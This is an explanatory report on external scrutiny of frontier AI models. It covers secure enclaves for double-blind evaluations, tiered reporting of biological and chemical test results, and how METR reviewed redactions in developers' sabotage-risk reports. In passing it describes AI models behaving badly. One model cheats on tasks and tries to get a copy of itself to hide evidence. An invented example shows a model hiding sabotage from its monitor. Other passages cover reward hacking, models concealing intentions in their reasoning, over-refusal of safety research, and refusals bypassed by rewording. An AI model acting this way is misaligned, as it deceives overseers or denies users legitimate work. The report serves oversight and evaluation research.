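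In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this out with Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server and the institute put a set of biology questions on another. Each added a mock version with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the code for the evaluation using only the mock versions.
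3. Both organisations read the code, along with rules on how it could use their material and who would receive the results. They could also check the enclave's fingerprint. Nothing could run until both had approved.
4. The real model and the real questions travelled, encrypted, into an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran the approved code.
5. The results went to the researcher who had proposed the test. The enclave then shut down and erased what was left.

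Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say that the run took under two hours once the model and questions were in place. OpenMined reports a shorter time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for agreeing on the computation and running it, with everyone on one call. Moving the material and computing the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reading and approving.

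The trial used no real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the test was five rows from a public dataset. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see how the model was built. The trial therefore showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, but not that either would trust the method with information whose exposure would seriously harm it.

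### The first test with real secrets

In 2026, outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests in August. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google DeepMind could not see the model's answers either.

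In 2024, each side had to show the other its code. Trask and colleagues have since described a way to hide parts of it. Software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two sets of numbers, and that nothing on the list can send data out of the enclave. The check assures the other side that its secrets can't leak through the hidden code, without revealing what the code does.

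This check did not cover everything, because some of the code that runs Gemini belongs to Google and rewriting it to use only open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Google's part in the set-up is a larger weakness. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against them. Here the cloud company was Google, whose model was being evaluated, and a Google service also signed and verified the attestation. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, and a small model's safety score would hardly have justified the risk. But an evaluator with more at stake would be wise to ask for another company's cloud and an independent check of the fingerprint.

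Enclaves can also have ordinary bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of a system that Meta built on enclaves to process users' messages privately. The firm found 28 problems, eight of which might have let an attacker get around the privacy protections. Meta's system used the same families of AMD and Nvidia technology as the 2024 trial.

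The Gemini test ran on a single Nvidia processor, but the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues say that running evaluations across many processors is the next problem to solve, but that the main bottleneck now is the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Some of that work may shrink with practice. The computing overhead is less than 5%. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on such evaluations and intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

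Beers and Toner conclude that developers can no longer treat privacy and trade secrets as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. That is becoming a fair point for tests that consist of questions and answers, but not for interviewing engineers or investigating an incident, where a person has to read the material to know what to ask next. The developer must also approve everything that runs, and Beers and Toner suggest that legislation may be needed where a company refuses.

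An enclave protects secrets only while they are inside it. After the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and scored them. The questions covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, so AVERI had to secure any dangerous answers on its own systems.

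## Reporting biological and chemical results to the public and to vetted readers

An evaluator that withholds a model's answers to dangerous biology questions still has to tell people what it found. In most subjects, it could publish its evidence, such as a hard mathematics problem and the model's solution, and let readers judge. But in biology and chemistry, the questions and answers can themselves be information hazards, and even a list of the steps where the model helped most would show a criminal where to use it.

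Reports can also create attention hazards by alerting malicious readers to a way of doing harm that they might not have considered, even if the reports give no technical detail.

An editor can't make a report safe just by deleting alarming words, because much of the dangerous knowledge is also ordinary medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that skilled people with bad intentions can make a dangerous task look like normal research. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which was safe but made the model much less useful to biologists. A report that left out almost all the biology would also be of little use to them.

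The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends describing methods and limits openly but withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. In a summary of that advice, the UK AI Security Institute gives chemical and biological datasets as an example of what to withhold, but evaluators must still decide how to handle most of a report.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

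The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biology evaluation into three tiers. The scheme reflects early thinking among the Forum's member companies. Information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard.

*Tier 1* is for everyone and covers the research question, the general field, the type of test, the expertise of any human participants, the models tested, how the evaluators analysed the results, the main findings and the study's limits. If the test is already public, the report should give its methods and results in full. Publishing this information lets outside scientists criticise the work and gives other readers some grounds for trusting it.

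A public report on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) should also show one sample question with the hazardous detail removed. An invented example might read: "A researcher growing [virus removed] finds that [step removed] keeps failing. Which of these five changes is most likely to help?" This doesn't help anyone make a weapon, but it shows readers that the test is multiple choice and that it concerns practical laboratory problems, which are harder to look up than textbook facts.

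*Tier 2* is for "trusted networks", which include government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers and go-betweens who help organisations share information. They may read the full threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and where AI would help them. They also get detailed methods, a detailed interpretation of the results, and the tools or extra training that evaluators used to get the best performance from the model. Experts need this information to find mistakes in an evaluation, but it could serve as instructions if published. For the worst threats, the Forum would keep even the full threat model mostly private.

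The Forum's experts disagreed about whether to publish the tools and extra training. Many wanted to, because a low score means little if nobody tried hard to get a high one. The Forum suggests that a public report could give the number of hours spent, or general principles such as giving the model tools, and leave out the rest.

*Tier 3* is for people who need the information to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies. It covers specific weaknesses in a named model, details of the training data that made a model better at biology, and private test sets. The Forum thinks the risk of sharing these more widely generally outweighs the benefit. A weakness can move to a wider tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

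The hypothetical virus finding from the start of this report would be split across all three tiers. The public could read that the model fixed a failed laboratory step in 14 of 20 attempts. A trusted biologist could also read why that step matters to someone making a weapon. Only the developer, and perhaps a government agency, would know what type of training data led to the improvement. The model's suggestion would probably go in this third tier too, at least if it worked unusually well.

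The Forum says the tier depends on the results for eight of its 18 kinds of information, including the names of the models and the main findings. If a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because an attacker can learn very little from a failed model's wrong answers, and the public has a strong interest in checking a reassuring claim.

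The drawback is that the public gets the least detail about the most serious results. A developer could also cite hazard to hide a result that is mainly embarrassing. And the guidance is unclear about whether to name a model that has a serious flaw and is already released. In one passage, the Forum favours naming a model that people can already use, so that outside security experts can help. In another, it advises against publishing which model was tested if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly raise the risk.

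### Who gets to be a vetted reader

The Forum lists types of trusted readers, but it doesn't say what checks they must pass, who decides, or how someone could challenge a refusal. Whoever holds the material therefore decides who gets access. This is usually the developer, though an evaluator controls access to its own test questions.

Anthropic already limits direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to individuals and organisations that it has vetted. Vetting for readers of restricted reports would presumably cover some of the same things, such as who they are, whom they work for and why they need access. It should also cover whether they can store a document safely and whether they have a financial interest in the result.

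A reader needs to understand the biology as well as having a clean record and a secure computer. People with years of laboratory experience can best judge whether a model's advice would work, but they are also the most able to use it. A policy official is a safer reader but may have to take the developer's interpretation on trust. One solution is to divide the material. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic's updated policy lets the company split the review of an unredacted risk report among several outside reviewers. A virologist could then read only the biology. But if nobody reads the whole report, reviewers could miss a problem that is only apparent from reading two sections together.

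Biologists have tried and failed to limit sensitive results to vetted readers. In December 2011 an advisory board to the US government asked two scientific journals to leave key methods out of papers about modified viruses and give the full versions only to people with a legitimate need. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly enough, partly because national and international rules were too complex. The board changed its recommendation after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full that year. AI developers have an easier task because they can start with a dozen readers under contract, but they release models every few months and can't spend half a year deciding who may read the results.

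"Trusted" can mean trusted to keep a secret or trusted not to cause trouble. If the developer picks the readers, it may exclude a well-qualified critic who has annoyed it, and it doesn't have to explain why.

Such a critic has to work from the public version. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* shows how much a critic can learn that way. Anthropic had judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Using only public evidence, the reviewers agreed that this was probably right. But they noticed that the judgment depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

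The reviewers also compared the resources given to the humans and the model in one automated test. Anthropic allowed the human participants two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (units of text), which would have cost about $50 at the list price of a related model. Based on researchers' wages, the reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. The reviewers needed more information to settle the question, but a vetted reader with access to that information might have settled it in an afternoon.

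It would help if someone other than the developer chose at least some of the readers, using published criteria, and explained any refusals. An easier step would be to let outside critics question the readers who have access. For example, a critic could ask whether the model's score was still rising when its budget ran out, and a vetted reader could publicly answer yes or no without either of them revealing any biological details.

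### What SecureBio published about two OpenAI models

SecureBio is one of the few evaluators with published rules about what it withholds. It removes or restricts hazardous information and protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it uses a list of prompts that it thinks models should refuse, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. The list is a good idea because SecureBio can't easily adjust it to suit a particular result, but the consultation matters too because the list is SecureBio's own.

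Developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result just for being unfavourable. SecureBio also says it publishes its own report alongside the developer's, where public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

SecureBio withholds some information from AI developers. It keeps a set of questions that it shares with nobody outside, and checks for leaks by comparing models' scores on those questions with their scores on the rest. It gives developers overall scores rather than results for each question, so they can't train a model to do well on particular items. This also means they can't see exactly which dangerous questions their model answered well.

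SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how the rules work. In April 2026, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of the model for eight days, with OpenAI's separate filters for biological content switched off.

| Subject | What the public could read | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Scores on four tests with margins of error, such as 52.0% on practical virology, and how human experts compared | The questions and the model's answers |
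| Refusals | How often the model refused in each test, from none at all to every run of one task | The full text of the requests |
| Design tasks | What each task asked for in general terms, the tools allowed and the basis for scoring | The specific biological targets and the correct solutions |
| Conversations with experts | Three PhD biologists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours with the models | Nearly all of the transcripts |

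The model scored higher than every human expert on the virology test. More surprisingly, in one design task it refused to recommend a tool for a risky purpose, but then named several that would have been correct answers. SecureBio printed this reply with the purpose and the tools replaced by general descriptions in brackets, so readers can see how the refusal failed without learning which tools to use.

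The report describes the tests clearly, but it could also have included a sample question with the hazardous detail removed, as the Forum's rule requires. SecureBio was more open than the Forum's tiers seem to allow when it told the public that people could weaken the named model's refusals by rewording their requests. The Forum would tell only trusted readers that a model can be exploited, and would not name the model. SecureBio's choice seems right, because almost anyone who has used a chatbot knows that wording matters, and SecureBio didn't say which wording works.

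SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the summer of 2026, says that a helpful-only version of the model reliably found a way past a safety check that commercial suppliers run on orders. The version meant for release refused the task. The public summary describes the method as already known and inconvenient in practice, but does not identify it. Readers learn how serious the problem is, but the supplier presumably needs the method itself to improve the check.

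SecureBio also published a poor result for the model's safeguards after its limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. A developer with the right to approve the report could have kept this result out of it.

### The STREAM standard for public reports

Restricted reports don't help ordinary readers of a system card judge whether a score of 60% is reassuring. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for what a developer should report about each chemical or biological benchmark. The group included people from METR and SecureBio and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The last column below is a rough judgment about hazard and is not part of the standard.

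| Group | What readers should learn | Likely hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat (3 criteria) | What danger the test concerns, which scores would be alarming or reassuring, and one sample question with an answer | The sample, unless the developer removes the dangerous parts |
| Construction and scoring (9) | How many questions there were, who wrote the answers, who marked the test and whether markers agreed | Low, apart from detailed marking guides |
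| Getting the best from the model (3) | The exact version tested, the safeguards in place and the effort made to bring out its abilities | High for methods of defeating safeguards |
| The model's performance (3) | Typical or best scores, margins of error and results under other conditions | Some, if results show which conditions unlock dangerous help |
| A comparison (5) | How human experts did on the same test, or another useful yardstick | Low |
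| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time for review and disagreements among staff | Low |

A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing for less. The minimum for the sample question criterion is one item with an answer, and the developer may redact major parts of it. Full credit requires a statement about whether the sample is typical.

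McCaslin and colleagues illustrate redaction with an invented question and answer. They black out the organism, the trait and all the laboratory steps, but say how many steps they removed, roughly how many words each passage had, and that the question is slightly harder than a typical one in the test. A reader can still tell that the test requires a long, detailed protocol. Producing one is a much stronger sign of ability than answering a multiple-choice question correctly.

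Developers don't lose points for leaving out sensitive details if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the body makes a statement about them in the system card. The statement needs to be specific to be useful. Readers learn almost nothing from "We reviewed the method," whereas "We read every prompt and think the testers got close to the model's best performance" gives them the body's view of how thorough the testing was.

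Even a minor detail such as the exact model version can affect how readers interpret a score. SecureBio reported in April that the later of the two GPT-5.5 versions it tested scored 53.2% on a test of rare expert knowledge. Its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a score of 68%, about nine points better than GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. The released GPT-5.5 may have done better than the version SecureBio tested in April. A reader who assumed both figures were for the same version would think one of them was wrong.

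STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so an honest account of a useless benchmark could get full marks. Its first version doesn't fully cover uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without an AI model's help, or open-ended probing by experts. Both can be closer to real misuse than a question-and-answer test, and they are harder to describe safely.

### Three developers' reports from 2025

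Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cards came out between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the text separately, then all three discussed each score and settled disagreements by consensus or, occasionally, by a vote. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing.

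Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, for example for tests marked by people and tests marked by software, so a card could be judged on at most 23. At least one card fully or partly met 16 of these, and eight were fully met somewhere. Individual tests did worse. The best-described tests at least partly met these shares of the criteria that applied to them:

- OpenAI's o3: 11 of 20
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4: 11 of 23
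- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro: 5 of 19

No card met the other seven criteria for any test. In particular, none included a sample question, fully described how testers brought out the model's abilities, or clearly stated what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

Two of the gaps made the results look quite different. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts, so readers of the original chart could see that the model had improved but not that it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. On one test the experts had faced a harder format, so that comparison favors the model.

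OpenAI used an easier version of a virology test than its designers later recommended. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, which suggests no progress, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on the recommended version. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and the designers had not yet published their recommendation, so this was hardly concealment. But a sentence on how the format might hide an improvement would have helped readers.

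Almost none of this information was dangerous. The experts' scores, the number of questions, the margin of error, the markers' qualifications and the time staff had to consider the results were each already public or could have been summarised in a line. A developer can say "we would have raised the risk level if the model had beaten experts on two more tests" without revealing any biology. Anthropic described one private benchmark as 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required facts or plans. One heavily redacted sample would have shown this while revealing almost nothing about the other 32.

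A full account of how testers got a model to perform at its best may be unsafe to publish, because it could include prompts that overcome refusals or data used to train the model further towards harm. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing as much of the account as is safe and letting an independent body check the rest.

The study is limited because its authors had all helped to write STREAM, covered only three cards from one spring, and chose developers that already disclosed more than most. They also thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. The numbers are best read as a description of good practice in early 2025.

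### Does hazard explain the secrecy?

For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They accept that some secrecy protects the public, but think protecting the public is unlikely to be "the full story", because developers also leave out important details that seem harmless to publish.

Ho and Berg's best example comes from Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set a level of concern at five times that baseline, which would be 125%. Either the scale went above 100% or the threshold meant something else, and Anthropic didn't explain which in the system card. Ho and Berg also couldn't tell whether the people who probed o3 for biological risks were experts. To their knowledge, xAI,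 Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had at that time released no information about whether they had run biological tests. Confirming that tests were run seems very unlikely to help a terrorist.

A defender of the developers could reply that harmless details become harmful in combination. Suppose one report breaks down a model's scores by topic, a second mentions the style of request that weakens its refusals, and a third lists the tools that improved its performance. None of them describes a weapon, but someone who read all three would learn which model to use, what to use it for, and how to phrase requests. Attackers can also use AI to search hundreds of reports for such connections.

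The Forum says that, after some results, evaluators may want to withhold even the branch of biology or details about the participants. Its concern seems to be that such details could reveal what was tested. If an evaluator recruited six specialists in an obscure subject, for example, their job titles might be enough.

This reply justifies leaving out some details, but only those about what the model can do or how to get it to do it. The maximum score, the margin of error and the number of markers describe the test, and combining them with other facts doesn't bring anyone closer to a weapon. If a developer thinks a particular combination of facts is dangerous, it can show the combination to an independent reader and publish that reader's opinion.

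The three system cards offer a further reason to side with Ho and Berg. All three used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind published labelled margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores. If either detail were hazardous, at least one company made a serious mistake by publishing it, and nobody seems to think so. The differences more likely reflect each team's habits. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write these reports to tight commercial schedules, and Reed and colleagues suggest that some omissions may protect commercially valuable methods or may be oversights. Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities, since a higher risk rating brings extra work and restrictions.

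Safety concerns probably explain a minority of the gaps in the 2025 reports, including some of the most important ones. Outsiders can't tell exactly how many, because a report usually looks the same whether the developer withheld a detail for safety or forgot to include it.

### The newest system cards

The latest cards give clear overall ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" for biological and chemical risk, and the company kept that rating for the versions it released in August. The *GPT-5.6 August update* distinguishes these versions from the July versions that remained in use in some products, so readers can tell which model the results describe.

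Anthropic has become more open about uncertainty in its assessments. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 could help make known weapons but fell short of its threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. Its card for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion, again with some uncertainty. STREAM recommends disclosing this kind of uncertainty, and doing so gives attackers no useful information.

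Developers can also report serious failures safely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The public learned how large the gap was and how long it lasted without seeing any dangerous exchange.

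The evidence behind the ratings has become harder to report. Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on experts' opinions of the model's strategic judgment and ideas, which a benchmark checklist such as STREAM covers poorly. A developer could answer every question about its multiple-choice tests in a model card and still report little of the evidence that decided its judgment. Readers would also want to know how many experts took part, how they were chosen, how long they spent and how much they disagreed, all of which is usually safe to publish.

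Outside checks are uneven too. Readers can compare OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 with SecureBio's. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version to assess other risks, but critics who reviewed the model's card found no sign of an independent check on chemical and biological risks. They suggested that, at a minimum, an outside assessor should see all the private data behind the company's judgment, ask the company follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They noted that SecureBio had already described such a review in its report on a recent Anthropic risk report.

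## Redacting a report and saying what was removed

Someone who has read the full version of a report can tell readers whether the published version represents it fairly. METR did this in October 2025 for Anthropic, which had removed some passages from a report on the risks of one of its models before publishing it. METR had read the full text, and it published its opinion of both the removals and the report's argument. Together, Anthropic and METR followed most of the steps in a careful redaction.

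### Six steps

Imagine an evaluator that has tested whether a model can hide sabotage from the system that monitors it. The evaluator's draft includes this invented paragraph:

> The new model hid its sabotage from the monitor in 9 of 60 trials, compared with 2 of 60 for the previous model. We attribute the increase to scale, since the new model used six times as much computing power. The monitor cannot detect changes made through Lantern, an internal tool. We do not think this monitor will be adequate if the next model grows by as much again.

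The developer wants to remove "six times" and the sentence about Lantern.

1. The developer proposes each removal separately, with a reason. It marks as few words as possible and explains what harm publication would do and how long the danger would last. Here it argues that rivals could estimate its training budget from "six times", and that an intruder could exploit the gap around Lantern until engineers close it. The evaluator can dispute reasons like these, but it can't do much with "confidential".
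2. The evaluator tests whether the conclusion depends on the removal. One way is to change the missing fact and see what happens. If Lantern had another name, nothing would change. If the new model had used only 1.2 times as much computing power, the evaluator would have little reason to blame scale, and its forecast would lose most of its support. Removing the figure would therefore be a material redaction, one that hides something the conclusion depends on.
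3. The two sides look for a summary to put in place of the missing words. "Between three and ten times" is enough to support the argument and tells rivals much less.
4. The evaluator marks the exact place and gives the kind of information removed, the reason, and when it might return. Summaries need marks too, because a reader who sees "between three and ten times" may think the evaluator knew no better.
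5. Someone who has read the full text comments on the removals in public. If the developer wrote the report, this should be an outsider.
6. The developer and, if the contract allows, the evaluator keep the full version with a list of the removals. Without it, nobody can restore a passage when the danger has passed or settle a later argument about what it contained.

The public version might then read:

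> The new model hid its sabotage from the monitor in 9 of 60 trials, compared with 2 of 60 for the previous model. We attribute the increase to scale, since the new model used between three and ten times as much computing power. [Exact figure removed because rivals could use it to estimate training costs.] The monitor does not cover every internal tool. [Name removed for security reasons until the developer closes the gap.] If computing power increases by as much again for the next model, we do not think this monitor will be adequate.

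If the developer refuses to publish even a range, the evaluator has to weaken its claim. For example, it could write that it suspects scale is the cause but cannot publish its reasons. This makes the report worse, but readers can still see which part of the argument is missing its support.

### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report (2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions on its own that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. The report was a rehearsal for future models, and Anthropic's safety policy did not yet depend on it, so the company had less at stake than in a real decision about whether to release a model.

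Anthropic said it removed text if publishing it would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR could read the full text, as could Anthropic's technical staff, including an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments.

Readers can learn more from some marks than from others. In one passage, Anthropic lists its reasons for thinking that the model is unlikely to do serious damage by quietly performing badly at safety research, and rates the strength of each. It then adds, "One additional weak mitigating factor has been redacted." Readers therefore know that the missing text supports Anthropic's conclusion and that Anthropic considers the support weak. A footnote about the filters on training data is less helpful, since Anthropic says there only that it removed some detail. Another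 mark is easy to miss because a search for "redacted" would not find it. When Anthropic discusses its measures against reward hacking, in which a model games a task to get a good score, it mentions in passing that the version it sent for review briefly described them.

METR received the draft on August 20, 2025, with the proposed removals and replacement text, so it could object before Anthropic finalized the public version. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) judged the redactions on four criteria that Anthropic had asked METR to use.

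- *Scope* concerns what the developer removed and how much. METR found the removals relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of internal research. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked all of them in place, which assures readers that the unmarked parts are intact.
- *Justification* concerns whether the reasons given in public are sound. METR agreed that the missing text fell under Anthropic's two grounds, and thought that some of it would plausibly help competitors.
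- *Balance* weighs the developer's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR's impression was that publishing each passage would have brought little benefit to transparency or safety, or would have done net harm.
- *Materiality* concerns whether any removal matters to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The last criterion is worded too narrowly, because a removal can also matter when it hides the reason for an *agreement*, as one did here. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 did not differ dramatically from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which many people had used without any sign of a serious attempt at sabotage. That argument depends on the evidence that the two models are similar, and Anthropic planned to remove some of it.

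METR recommended that Anthropic summarise a rough estimate of the increase in "effective compute" between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, along with the comparison between Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1. The increase in effective compute is how much more computation it would have taken to get the same improvement without better algorithms. Readers of the final report learn that reviewers saw the estimate and some details about Opus 4.1. METR thought it appropriate to withhold the estimate and the details, and said that no other removals were material to its assessment.

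This was a modest improvement. Readers know what kind of evidence METR saw and that Anthropic thinks the difference is small enough, but they don't get even a range. METR received an explanation of the method and some further checks but couldn't directly verify the estimate, so the public is relying on METR's reading of Anthropic's own figure.

### What changed between drafts

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic revised the report to address many of the issues and answered others in conversation or in writing. Some of the issues in the final list were also new, so the difference between the totals is not the number of issues Anthropic fixed.

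If Anthropic answered an objection privately, METR may have left it off its list even though the gap in the published argument remained. A reader who noticed the same gap would not know that METR had asked about it or how Anthropic had answered.

The most valuable correction came from METR's questions rather than from the redacted text. METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of facts that outside testers normally have to assume. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such penalties might have taught the model to hide those intentions, which would make clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first replied that any pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic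 revised parts of the report and acknowledged "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions.

METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. It tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had done only one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under their non-disclosure agreement and made no changes.

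### The same criteria, five months later

Anthropic promised in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to ask every internal or external reviewer who saw the redacted text to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. METR applied the same four criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026).

Anthropic had removed five passages and explained each removal in a footnote. It gave intellectual property as the reason for four of them. METR found that one of these four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security as another. METR agreed that publishing any of the five in full would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have released part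 of one passage with little downside.

These complaints are small, but METR could not have made them without reading the redacted passages. They are also a reason to believe METR when it approves of the rest.

METR also told readers when private information had led it to drop an objection, by labeling the objection "Issue resolved by private correspondence." For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR originally objected that this meant little without an analysis of the cause. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection but left a note of it. Readers can therefore see that an explanation satisfied METR, though not what the explanation was.

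In a few places, METR's review included facts missing from Anthropic's report. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that might reward power-seeking, and wrote that the scan had failed on "a small minority" of tasks. METR reported that the figure was 4% and that Anthropic had done a basic human check of the tasks where the scan failed.

### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

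For its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR wrote the report itself and OpenAI reviewed the text, so no outsider compared the full and public versions. METR stated in the report that the redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Sato, who works at METR, listed what was missing:

- further details and specific wording from the assurance checklist
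- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1

A list like this is quick to write and informative. It suggests, for instance, that OpenAI did not remove a test score. But a comment thread is a poor place for it, because many readers of the report will never look there. Sato also didn't give a separate reason for each removal or say where in the report the missing text had been.

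The missing checklist details concerned evidence that METR considered useful. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. This is compatible with Sato's statement, because METR had seen the full checklist and removing details from the public text gave it no reason to change its mind. Readers had not seen the full checklist, so they lost part of the reason for agreeing. An evaluator that writes "no redaction affected our conclusions" tells readers what it believes, but they also need to know whether the remaining evidence is enough to support that belief. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report partly filled this gap two months later, because it included a checklist similar to the one METR had used for GPT-5.

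METR has continued to publish notes on its independence. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR (2026) was more explicit about GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. But it warned that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

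That right could have affected METR's main conclusion about Sol. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Its estimates for Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted the model's frequent cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could presumably have blocked METR from publishing that conclusion.

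In practice, OpenAI let METR publish some unflattering material. METR reported that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and that in one of OpenAI's internal incidents the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. But the note on independence has no list of removals like Sato's, so readers can see that the conclusions did not change but can't tell whether any supporting details were removed.

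### Redaction statements

In 2026, METR began putting a short redaction statement at the top of some reports, including the *Frontier Risk Report* on four AI companies. In a redaction statement, the evaluator explains what the developer could remove and whether anything important is missing. If one of the four companies had removed something important without a note in the text, METR would have "qualified" the statement to warn readers.

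The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims did not meet that standard, so METR did not mention their removal. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a reason for developers to make clearer commitments about what evaluators can disclose, since longer reports alone would not solve the problem.

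METR says it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. Most of these choices are reasonable on their own. But a redaction statement covers only what companies removed, so it would not reveal claims that an evaluator left out because it expected an objection.

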